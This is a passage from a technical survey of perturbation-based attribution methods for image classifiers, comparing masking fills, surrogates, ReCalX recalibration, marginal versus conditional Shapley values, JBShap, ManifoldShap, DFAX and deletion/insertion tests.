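Besides accuracy, they want this because they suppose that people expect an explanation to reflect what a network has learned from data. For example, a network might be trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a method might explain its judgments by replacing the word with a mask symbol absent from the training data. No data shaped the network's output for that symbol, so the output depends on the network's random starting weights and its designers' settings. Yet the method compares every word's score with that output. The same problem arises when a method covers a wheel in an image with a grey square.

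The training also changed the results of a search. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues drew many random sets of words and kept the one that best preserved the network's confidence. The selected sets gave an ordinary network 1.54 points more confidence than the complete text did, but they gave a network trained on masked text 15.38 points less. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push confidence to an extreme. This supports the suspicion that a search for extremal perturbations partly selects the classifier's errors, though the evidence comes from text rather than images.

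For photographs, Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches in each image blacked out at random, so the shapes of the masks gave no clue to the class. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, the same as for an ordinary ResNet-50. The new network kept its predicted labels through the removal of many more patches, and its LIME map now did better than a random ranking in the removal test.

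However, half of 196 patches chosen at random form a scattered pattern, and almost never the single compact region that an extremal perturbation keeps. An image showing only one sharp-edged disc may still be unlike anything in the training data of a network that has learned to handle scattered holes. Adapting the network to a particular explanation method would require training it with masks like those the method produces.

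### Surrogates that predict the original's output

Hase and colleagues train on the correct labels. A surrogate instead learns to predict the output of an existing classifier from part of its input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, run the original classifier f on a complete image x, hide a random set of pixels, and give only the visible ones, x_S, to a second network g. They then adjust g to minimise the average of

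(f(x) − g(x_S))²

The original never receives an incomplete image, so it never has to extrapolate.

Many complete images can share the same visible pixels, but g must give one answer for all of them. For any fixed set of visible pixels, the expected error splits into two parts:

E[(f(x) − g)² | x_S] = Var(f(x) | x_S) + (g − E[f(x) | x_S])²

The variance doesn't depend on g. The other part is zero when g equals E[f(x) | x_S], the original classifier's average output over all complete images that agree with the visible pixels. Suppose 70% of the photographs consistent with a visible wheel arch receive a "car" probability of 0.9, and the other 30% receive 0.2. The best answer is 0.69, with an expected error of about 0.10. Answering 0.9, which is right for 70% of the photographs, raises the error to about 0.15.

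Conditional fills estimate this average by generating many possible completions. A surrogate learns it directly, without generating pixels. Whether this average gives redundant pixels the right credit is a separate question.

On handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0448 for marginal fills, 0.0257 for conditional fills from a variational autoencoder, and 0.0121 for the surrogate. An error of zero is impossible because the visible pixels don't fully determine the original classifier's output. The comparison somewhat favours the surrogate because it is trained to minimise this error. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many network runs as the autoencoder for equally precise estimates. However, each new classifier needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same images.

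Covert and colleagues make a surrogate by fine-tuning a vision transformer. They choose the number of visible patches uniformly between none and all, then choose the patches at random, and minimise

Σₖ fₖ(x) log[fₖ(x) / gₖ(x_S)]

Here k runs over the classes. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and its average is lowest at the same conditional average. They then train a third network to turn a photograph into Shapley values for all its patches in a single run. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from a standard sampling method after 120,000 runs. Because two additional networks must be trained first, the saving matters most to someone who has many photographs to explain.

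A surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its error on any one mask. Nobody knows the true conditional average for a particular photograph, and a search that tries thousands of masks may still pick the ones where the surrogate's output is too high.

### Recalibrating the classifier with ReCalX

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the images to which it gives "car" a probability of 0.8 should show cars. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) introduced ReCalX, a method that restores calibration on masked images without retraining the network. A fuller paper, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), adds more classifiers and tests.

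Both papers prove how miscalibration distorts the measured importance of a region. Let v(S) be the amount by which revealing region S lowers the classifier's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Then

v(S) = B + I(S) − CE(S)

B is a bias from the fill and is the same for every region. I(S) is the information about the true class in the classifier's output when only S is visible, and CE(S) is the calibration error of that output. If B is zero, a region with 1.2 units of information and a calibration error of 0.4 has a measured value of 0.8, while a region with 1.0 units and an error of 0.05 has a measured value of 0.95. The less informative region therefore appears more important.

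This result concerns averages over a dataset. For a single map, the papers give an upper limit on the mean squared difference from the map that a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce:

2 CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ))

CE_max is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible pixels, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. At 95% probability, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference between two such maps cannot exceed 4. The limit is therefore uninformative for these maps at 95%, and the evidence for better individual maps comes from the experiments.

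ReCalX uses temperature scaling, which divides every raw class score z by a number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With only two classes and scores of 4 and 2, the leading class has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one T to intact images. ReCalX fits a separate T for each amount of masking:

1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% masked into ten equal bins.
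2. For each bin, apply ten random masks to each of 200 labelled photographs, which gives 2,000 masked images.
3. Find the T that minimises the average loss on these images.
4. When computing a map, use the T for the share of the image that is masked.

The fitting takes 20,000 runs of the classifier and doesn't change its weights. The table gives the largest calibration error on ImageNet across all masking levels. SigLIP is a network that matches images with written descriptions.

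| Classifier and fill | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer, zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50, blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121, blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
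| SigLIP, blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 80% to 97%. A single temperature made the vision transformer's calibration worse, which supports adjusting the correction to the amount masked. The error usually grew as more of the image was masked, but ResNet50's was largest at low levels of masking. Its error was also nearly the same with both fills, and a temperature fitted to intact photographs removed more than half of it. Much of ResNet50's miscalibration therefore probably has little to do with masking.

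The gains in the maps are smaller. On 200 photographs with zeros as the fill, a measure of how much LIME maps change after tiny changes to the image fell by 12% for ResNet50 and 23% for the vision transformer. Some other entries in that comparison look doubtful because, when the method removes one region at a time, ResNet50 and SigLIP each have the same uncorrected average to three decimals with zeros as with blur, which is unlikely for such different fills.

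In the earlier paper, Decker and colleagues compared maps with regions that people had marked as important. The rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet's Shapley values, but only from 0.204 to 0.211 for SigLIP's LIME maps. The share of positive attribution inside the object's box rose by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. As with the pointing game, closer agreement with human annotations doesn't show that the new maps describe the classifier better. The fuller paper tests this more directly by removing the highest-ranked features and retraining. Performance fell more when the features were ranked after ReCalX, but the test covers only tabular data.

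A classifier can also be well calibrated without making useful predictions. With 1,000 equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.001 for every image is perfectly calibrated. A high temperature moves the output towards these equal probabilities, so ReCalX can reduce calibration error on heavily masked images largely by making the classifier less confident. It doesn't change which class ranks first, so a half-masked car classified as "crossword puzzle" is still classified that way after the correction.

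### Whether it is still the same classifier

Jain and colleagues warn that findings about a retrained network might not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues go further, arguing that there is no fact about what a single trained classifier would have output if the masked image had been familiar, because a network trained on masked images is a different network.

One reply is that the adapted model gives nearly the same predictions as the original on complete images. With token dropping, these predictions are identical, because the weights stay the same and a complete image loses no tokens. But this helps only if the classifier is already a transformer. If we replaced a ResNet with a transformer to get cleaner maps, we would be explaining the wrong model.

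ReCalX divides all of an image's scores by the same positive number. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the scores, so every image, complete or masked, keeps its predicted label. A complete photograph belongs to the lowest masking bin, so its confidence changes too unless that bin's temperature is 1. Decker and colleagues regard the underlying behaviour as preserved, which is fair for the labels but not for the probabilities that perturbation maps use.

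An ideal surrogate also passes, because only one image matches the visible pixels when all of them are visible, so the conditional average is the original classifier's output for that image. A trained surrogate only approximates this, and in Covert and colleagues' scheme only about one training mask in 200 leaves the whole image visible. Because a surrogate learns from the original classifier's outputs, it also reproduces that classifier's mistakes. A good surrogate will label red vans "fire engine" if the original does, whereas a network trained on the correct labels may not.

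Agreement with the original classifier on complete images is still a weak test for a surrogate, because the map depends on the surrogate's outputs for incomplete images. On those images, the surrogate is meant to differ from the original by replacing the original's response to a hole with an average of the original's outputs over real photographs. The resulting map describes how the original behaves on real photographs, but it can't show how the original responds to a grey square.

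Of the ways to adapt a classifier, retraining on masked images gives the least assurance that its predictions stay the same. Hase and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points in accuracy, but two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of images. Their proposal avoids this problem if people also use the network trained on masked images, because the explanation then concerns the right model. This is only an option for someone who can still choose how to train the model.

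## Whether realistic perturbations settle which pixels deserve the credit

Inpainters, patch samplers and surrogates are all ways to estimate the classifier's average output over conditional fills. A perfect estimate would eliminate the extrapolation but would not determine how to divide the credit among pixels that carry the same information. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect conditional fill makes that division better or worse.

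### Value functions and Shapley values

A value function v assigns a number to every set S of visible pixels, namely the output to expect from the classifier f when it has only those pixels to go on. It has two main versions:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S is the set of visible pixels, and X_R is the set of random replacements for the rest, drawn from the marginal distribution in the first version and the conditional distribution in the second. In both, all the replacements come from the same image, so they are consistent with one another. The marginal version removes only the dependence between the replacements and the visible pixels. A fixed fill such as blur works like the marginal version, but uses one replacement instead of averaging over many.

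The value function does not yet show how much each pixel contributed. Removing one pixel at a time compares v for the whole image with v for the image without that pixel. The search for an extremal perturbation looks for a small set S with a high v(S). The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, averages a pixel's contribution over every order in which one could reveal the pixels:

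φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain pixel i, and n is the number of pixels. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i. With two pixels there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the difference between v for the whole image and v for no pixels. A pixel that never changes v gets zero. Two pixels that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. If one value function is a weighted sum of others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

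### Two pixels that always match

A tiny example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far the two versions can differ. An image has two pixels, each either 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal. Half of the images are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model returns the value of pixel 1 and ignores pixel 2. For the image (1, 1), the value functions are:

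| Visible pixels | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only when pixel 2 alone is visible. The marginal version then sets pixel 1 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version sets pixel 1 to 1, because pixel 1 must be 1 whenever pixel 2 is.

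This difference changes the result of every attribution rule. The marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, while the conditional values are 0.25 for each. Removing one pixel at a time gives 0.5 and 0 with marginal fills, but 0 for both with conditional fills, because the remaining pixel determines the missing one. A search for a single sufficient pixel finds pixel 1 with marginal fills. With conditional fills the two pixels tie, so the choice between them would depend on the starting point or some other arbitrary setting.

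The marginal fill appears to be the clear winner, since the model really does ignore pixel 2. But suppose that someone replaces the model with

g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The term in brackets is zero whenever the pixels match, so g returns the same output as the old model on every real image. On the two mixed images, which never occur, g returns 11 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1). Marginal fills create these images. With only pixel 1 visible, the output is 11 or 1, an average of 6. With only pixel 2 visible, it is 1 or −10, an average of −4.5. The marginal Shapley values are now

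φ₁ = ½(6 − 0.5) + ½(1 + 4.5) = 5.5

φ₂ = ½(−4.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 6) = −5

No test on real data could distinguish the two models, yet pixel 2 gets no credit in one map and a large negative score in the other. The conditional values are still 0.25 for each pixel. They would be the same for a model that returned pixel 2 and ignored pixel 1, so they can't show which pixel a model uses.

Both weaknesses have the same cause. If two pixels always match, the claim that a model uses one and not the other is a claim about what it would do if they differed. Testing that claim requires querying the model on images where they do differ, or looking inside the model, so a method that only queries the model on realistic images can't test it.

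Training may not determine the answer either. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits this data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, and its marginal Shapley values for the image (1, 1) are w₁/2 and w₂/2. Because the pixels are always equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. The data fix the total credit, but how marginal fills divide it depends on the starting weights. Hase and colleagues raised the same worry about unfamiliar mask symbols, but here each pixel value is ordinary on its own.

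### The case for staying on the data

Frye and colleagues, who proposed training surrogates to estimate the conditional average, consider it an advantage that two models with identical outputs on real data get identical explanations. Otherwise, a developer could change a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide what it does on real ones.

They demonstrated this on census records. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year with 85% accuracy. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network had the same accuracy and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. Its conditional values stayed close to the original network's because marital status and other entries still carried much of the same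 information.

Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer, using 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite number. A model designed to find unusual points detected every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal fills, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional fills produced far fewer errors.

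The marginal fills failed because they created new outliers. Combining some features from a point whose hidden number is 1 with the rest from a point whose hidden number is 0 breaks the pattern that the model uses to detect outliers. This is good evidence that extrapolation does harm. The comparison somewhat favours conditional fills, because the "correct" answer comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, not from how the model works internally, though a model that finds every outlier must respond to the broken pattern in some way.

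On handwritten digits, the conditional maps showed the strokes clearly, while the marginal maps were fainter and more diffuse. With marginal fills, the network could make sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels were original. The clearer strokes are weak evidence on their own, because conditional maps reflect the structure of the data no matter which network they explain.

In another experiment, they trained a model to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results matched the conditional Shapley values of the original model. This is expected, because if a classifier's output equals the true probability of the class, its conditional value for a set of pixels is the probability of the class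 given those pixels. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also means that all such classifiers have the same conditional map, however differently they work.

### The case against conditional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional values confuse observing an input with setting it. Observing that pixel 2 is 1 tells us that pixel 1 is 1 as well. Setting pixel 2 to 1 in the image file does nothing to pixel 1. To find out what an input does to a model's output, one has to set it and leave the others alone. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" stands for setting a value, the quantity they want is

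E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

This is the marginal value function. The equation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world, because it concerns only how a program's inputs affect its output. Two pixels in a photograph may match because the same tyre produced both, but inside the computer they are numbers that we can change independently.

They therefore consider the 0.25 that pixel 2 receives an error. They explain that it is consistent with the Shapley rule that a pixel with no effect gets zero, because the rule applies to the value function and not to the model. Pixel 2 has no effect on the model, but revealing it raises the conditional value from 0.5 to 1.

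The dispute affects SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined it with conditional averages, then approximated these with marginal ones because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the right quantity and the definition is wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

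On their account, the marginal values for g are also correct. Changing pixel 2 from 1 to 0 while pixel 1 stays at 1 raises the output from 1 to 11, so a negative score for pixel 2 accurately describes the program. One can accept this and still ask why anyone should care about an image that never occurs. The two sides disagree about the census example in the same way. The retrained network's output barely responds to the entry for sex, so a marginal value of zero correctly describes the effect of changing it. But the network may still treat men and women differently through their marital status, which the marginal value for sex does not reveal.

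*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises both versions and calls the choice between them a catch-22. It illustrates the problem with marginal values using a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third input without regard to the others nearly always breaks this relationship, so the model is evaluated on a case it has learned nothing about.

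Conditional values require a separate probability distribution for each set of visible inputs. There are 2^d such sets for d inputs, or about 10^236 for a handwritten digit image with 784 pixels. Any practical method must therefore model how the inputs relate to one another, and errors in that model can change the explanation even though the classifier stays the same.

Conditional values also depend on which inputs one counts. Suppose the two-pixel image gains a third pixel, which always matches the others and which the model ignores. Each pixel's conditional Shapley value is now one-sixth (about 0.17). Pixel 1's score has fallen by a third, although the model's output on every real image is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers only because one included a redundant variable and the other didn't. The marginal values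 don't have this problem in the example, since pixel 1 keeps its 0.5 and the other two pixels get 0.

### Breaking the tie with causal knowledge

*Asymmetric Shapley values* keeps the conditional value function but drops the condition that equally informative inputs must receive equal credit. It averages only over the orders of the inputs that the user considers appropriate. In the two-pixel example, whichever pixel always comes first gets a conditional value of 0.5, and the other gets 0.

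The order should reflect which inputs cause others. In a model of census income, Frye, Rowat and Feige put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight entries. A person's sex can affect their occupation, for example, but not the other way round. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but its value with the restricted orders was the largest of any entry, at about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Two other entries in the same data, marital status and "relationship", were a real case of the two matching pixels. According to the marginal values, the model relied more on marital status, but the two entries are so closely linked that their conditional values were equal.

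This approach helps little with photographs. Neighbouring pixels on a tyre match because the same tyre produced both, and neither pixel causes the other. Any order that put one first would be arbitrary, and the credit would depend on it.

### Different purposes

Later papers often cite the view of Chen and colleagues (2020) that neither value function is right for every purpose. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, summarise this advice as "pick one's poison" for the application at hand. A conditional average is better suited to finding which parts of a photograph carry the evidence for a class, because that question is about relationships in the data. It is less suited to predicting how a model would respond to a damaged camera sensor, which requires knowing which pixels the model uses, including on images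 unlike the training data.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, accept that these are different aims but think the first has few practical uses, because people normally want to understand a model on the kind of data it was built for. This underestimates how useful the first aim is for image classifiers. People will use a classifier on photographs that its training data didn't cover, and they often make attribution maps to find out in advance whether it will fail on them.

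The same point applies to other attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical conditions one prefers.

### Weighting by how common an image is

Yeh and colleagues tried to avoid the choice. Their Joint Baseline Shapley method, or JBShap, replaces the removed pixels with a fixed fill x′ and multiplies the classifier's output by the probability density p of the resulting image:

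v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

If an image is very unlikely, p is close to zero and the classifier's response to it hardly affects v. With a fill of (0, 0), both pixels in the example get 0.25 under both the original model and g. Yeh and colleagues prove that v is the only value function that satisfies a particular set of conditions, one of which limits how much v can change when the model changes on rare inputs.

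They also prove that conditional values fail this condition. To see how, suppose that mixed images in the two-pixel example are rare instead of impossible, with the pixels matching in 98% of images and each of the two mixed images making up 1%. The conditional Shapley values for the image (1, 1) are then 0.26 and 0.24 for the original model, but 0.46 and 0.04 for g. If the multiplier in g is 100 instead of 10, they are 2.26 and −1.76. A sufficiently extreme output on the mixed images can make up for their low weight, so the effect is a greater danger with raw class scores than with probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

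In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues built a model that was biased by sex, then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex only on unrealistic inputs. More than 99% of its predictions on test data stayed the same. The score for sex became negative with marginal fills, fell by more than half with two estimates of the conditional values, and fell only slightly with JBShap. For one of the conditional estimates, the researchers had tampered with the surrogate, so the result shows that a manipulated surrogate can pass the usual checks but doesn't establish that an unmanipulated one would have given a misleading score.

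Yeh and colleagues also raise a problem with faithful surrogates. A surrogate learns from a finite set of images, and with photographs, a large visible region usually matches only one training image. The classifier's average output over the matching images is then its output for that one image. A network flexible enough to memorise its training data would learn this output instead of the true conditional average, and every region would appear sufficient by itself.

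The evidence for JBShap on photographs is mixed. The researchers tested it on 50 photographs, using a ResNet-18 trained on 50 ImageNet classes. On the deletion metric, where lower is better, the plain fixed fill, which ignores the density, scored best at 0.504, followed by JBShap at 0.549 and the conditional surrogate at 0.556. JBShap came first when they instead measured the fall in the product of the output and the density, which is the quantity it explains. For a photograph of an alligator, JBShap's map concentrated on the head, while the other two maps covered the whole animal.

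Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that JBShap explains the wrong function. They give an example with two independent standard normal inputs and a model f = exp(x₁²/2), which uses only the first. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The averaged version of JBShap therefore gives no credit to x₁, the only input the model uses.

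### Discarding unrealistic fills

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which leaves the classifier's output as it is and restricts the inputs instead. One draws marginal fills, uses a second classifier to judge which of the resulting images are realistic, and averages the output over those alone:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

Z is the set of images that count as realistic. ManifoldShap differs from a conditional fill in how it weights those images. Suppose a car's front wheel is hidden, and 1% of training photographs have a wheel in that position, 3% have a pedestrian's legs, and 96% have something that would look absurd there (the figures are invented). A conditional fill takes the rest of the car into account and gives a wheel a probability of 95% and legs 5%. ManifoldShap discards the absurd fills and keeps the others in their original proportions, which gives a wheel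 25% and legs 75%. If the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.92 with a wheel and 0.84 with legs, the conditional average is 0.916 and the ManifoldShap average is 0.86. The wheel therefore gets some credit under ManifoldShap, and no image shows a car with a lawn where its wheel should be.

The drawback is that the method discards 96% of the fills in this example, even though only one small region is missing. If half of the photograph were missing, almost no marginal fill would match the rest, and the method would need an enormous number of draws to find a few that did.

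On the original two-pixel example, ManifoldShap gives each pixel 0.25 if Z contains only the real images, and the marginal values if Z also contains the mixed ones. If the mixed images are rare, the user has to decide whether they are common enough to include, and the values jump from one answer to the other at that threshold. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging Z gives a truer picture of which inputs the model uses but less protection from its behaviour on strange inputs.

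One experiment tested both sides of the trade-off using two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. A second version of the model also responded to the second input, but only outside the region containing 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked the second input as more important across 500 data points.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
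|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

A test on the criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida had a similar result. Taufiq and colleagues built a classifier that used only race for realistic records and two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race as the most important input for most defendants and never chose an irrelevant column. The marginal and conditional methods and the averaged version of JBShap all chose an irrelevant column more often than race. The conditional method failed because the researchers had correlated these columns with race. However, the researchers used the same boundary Z to build the deceptive classifier and to run ManifoldShap. Someone investigating a real classifier wouldn't know where its behaviour changes, so the test shows how well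 the method works when Z is in exactly the right place.

### Attribution without altered images

Li and Ting avoid altered images altogether. They define an attribution as valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset. Their method, Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations or DFAX, needs only the classifier's predictions for the images in the dataset. The score of pixel s is

I(s) = p(xₛ | predicted class) − p(xₛ | all other classes)

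Each term is the density of that pixel's value, either among the images the classifier put in the class or among those it put in any other class. A pixel scores highly if its value is common in the predicted class and rare elsewhere. In the two-pixel example, both pixels are always 1 in one class and always 0 in the other. If we use simple proportions in place of densities, each pixel gets a score of 1, so they tie again.

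DFAX is fast and did well on the usual tests. On handwritten digits, its deletion score was 0.161, against 0.459 for the best competing method, and its insertion score was 0.927, against 0.713. On small pictures of clothing, its lead in deletion was narrower, at 0.230 against 0.257. These tests replace pixels with random noise, which produces the kind of altered image that the definition rules out for explanations.

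Because DFAX scores each pixel separately, it can miss pixels that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent pixels are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the classifier predicts class A exactly when they differ. Each pixel then has the same distribution in both classes, so both score zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. DFAX also gives pixels the same scores for any two classifiers that make the same predictions on the dataset. Li and Ting note that the true labels can replace the predictions, so that the method explains the data without any classifier. For a highly accurate classifier, the two explanations would be almost the same.

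JBShap, ManifoldShap restricted to real images, and DFAX all give the two matching pixels equal scores. No formula that ignores the mixed images can avoid this tie, because without those images the model that uses pixel 1 is indistinguishable from the model that uses pixel 2.

### Objects and their usual backgrounds

Dabkowski and Gal's example of polar bears and snow has the same structure as the two pixels. Suppose the bear is one region, the snow is the other, and neither appears in the data without the other. One classifier recognises the bear and another recognises the snow. If we hide the bear, a perfect conditional fill puts a bear back, and if we hide the snow, it puts snow back. The two classifiers therefore always give the same output, so their maps are identical and can't show that the second classifier relies on the snow as a shortcut.

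A marginal fill can reveal a shortcut by putting the bear on a lawn. That image is outside the training data, but a zoo visitor could take such a photograph. A bear with a grey square over its face is also off-distribution, but it doesn't represent a situation that the classifier might have to handle. When someone uses a map to look for shortcuts, the relevant standard is whether the photograph could exist, and the training data may be too narrow to show that.

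Exceptions in the data help if one explains the right photograph. Suppose again that the two regions match in 98% of images, with bears appearing without snow in 1% and snow without bears in another 1%. For an ordinary photograph of a bear on snow, the conditional Shapley values are 0.26 for the bear and 0.24 for the snow if the classifier recognises bears, and the reverse if it recognises snow. Errors in the fill could easily hide so small a difference. For a photograph of a bear without snow, the results are far apart:

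| Classifier recognises | Output | Credit for bear region | Credit for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bear | 1 | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| The snow | 0 | 0.24 | −0.74 |

A few real photographs of an object away from its usual background can reveal more about a shortcut than a very realistic fill applied to a typical photograph, because the classifier's output on them shows whether it relies on the background, without anyone computing a map. Where no such photographs exist, researchers can paste the object onto other backgrounds, as in the study of seals in Glacier Bay, although the classifier may then respond to traces of the editing.

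### Grouping pixels into regions

If the two matching pixels form a single region, its credit is v for the whole image minus v for no pixels, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the same for marginal and conditional fills, for removing regions one at a time and for Shapley values, and for the original model and g. The two pixels are always kept or replaced together, so no mixed images arise and the credit doesn't have to be divided between them.

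The same reasoning supports scoring a whole tyre instead of its individual pixels, and it also implies that pixels should be grouped together when they predict one another. The usual methods of dividing an image don't select for that. LIME's superpixels, for example, separate the front and back wheels of a car, although seeing one makes the other very likely, and may combine a dark tyre with its shadow.

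Conditional Shapley values are also sensitive to how finely one divides the image. Suppose that the wheel and the bodywork of a car are each enough for a confident prediction. With two regions, each gets half the credit. If the segmentation divides the bodywork into ten pieces, each still enough by itself, then all eleven regions get an equal share. The wheel's share falls from one-half to one-eleventh, although the photograph and the classifier are the same. Kumar and colleagues' result about redundant variables implies that adding up the pieces' scores doesn't restore the original split, since together they get ten-elevenths of the credit rather than half.

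Larger regions also give less detailed explanations. Combining the wheels, doors and windows into one region called "car" removes the need to divide credit among them, but the map can no longer show whether the classifier relies on the wheels. If bears and snow always appear together, grouping the parts that predict each other makes the whole photograph one region, and the map can only give it a single number.

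## Testing attribution maps when the test itself perturbs images

Researchers have no agreed rule for dividing credit, so they usually compare attribution maps by experiment. Most of these experiments remove the pixels that a map ranks highly and measure how far the classifier's output falls. As with perturbation methods, the classifier is run on altered images, so it is hard to tell whether its output fell because evidence was removed or because the altered image was unfamiliar.

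### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose that deletion tests of two maps of the same photograph of a car produce these (invented) class probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The deletion metric is the area under each curve. If we join the points with straight lines, the area for map A is

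0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2) = 0.26

The area for map B is 0.45. Map A has the lower area, so it does better on this test. Insertion adds pixels back, starting from an empty image in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) and from a blurred one in Elliott and colleagues' comparison.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both metrics because neither depends on human annotations. A map can therefore score well on them for highlighting a shortcut in the background, unlike in the pointing game.

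*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computed attribution maps at several resolutions for 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps did better on deletion, while coarser maps did better on insertion because they are more spread out and so restore secondary evidence sooner. The paper prefers deletion because its altered images start out close to the photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. But every deletion curve ends at a blank image, so this advantage holds only early in the curve.

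### How an inaccurate map can score well

In the example, removing the fifth of the pixels that map A ranks highest lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50. Those pixels may cover the wheels and headlights, or they may be dots scattered across the picture, in which case replacing them may leave a speckled image unlike anything in the training data. The curve would be the same in both cases.

The second effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. As in Carter and colleagues' similar experiment, the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

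*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ordering in a deletion test of several attribution methods. It concludes that the score falls both because information is lost and because the remaining pixels are isolated.

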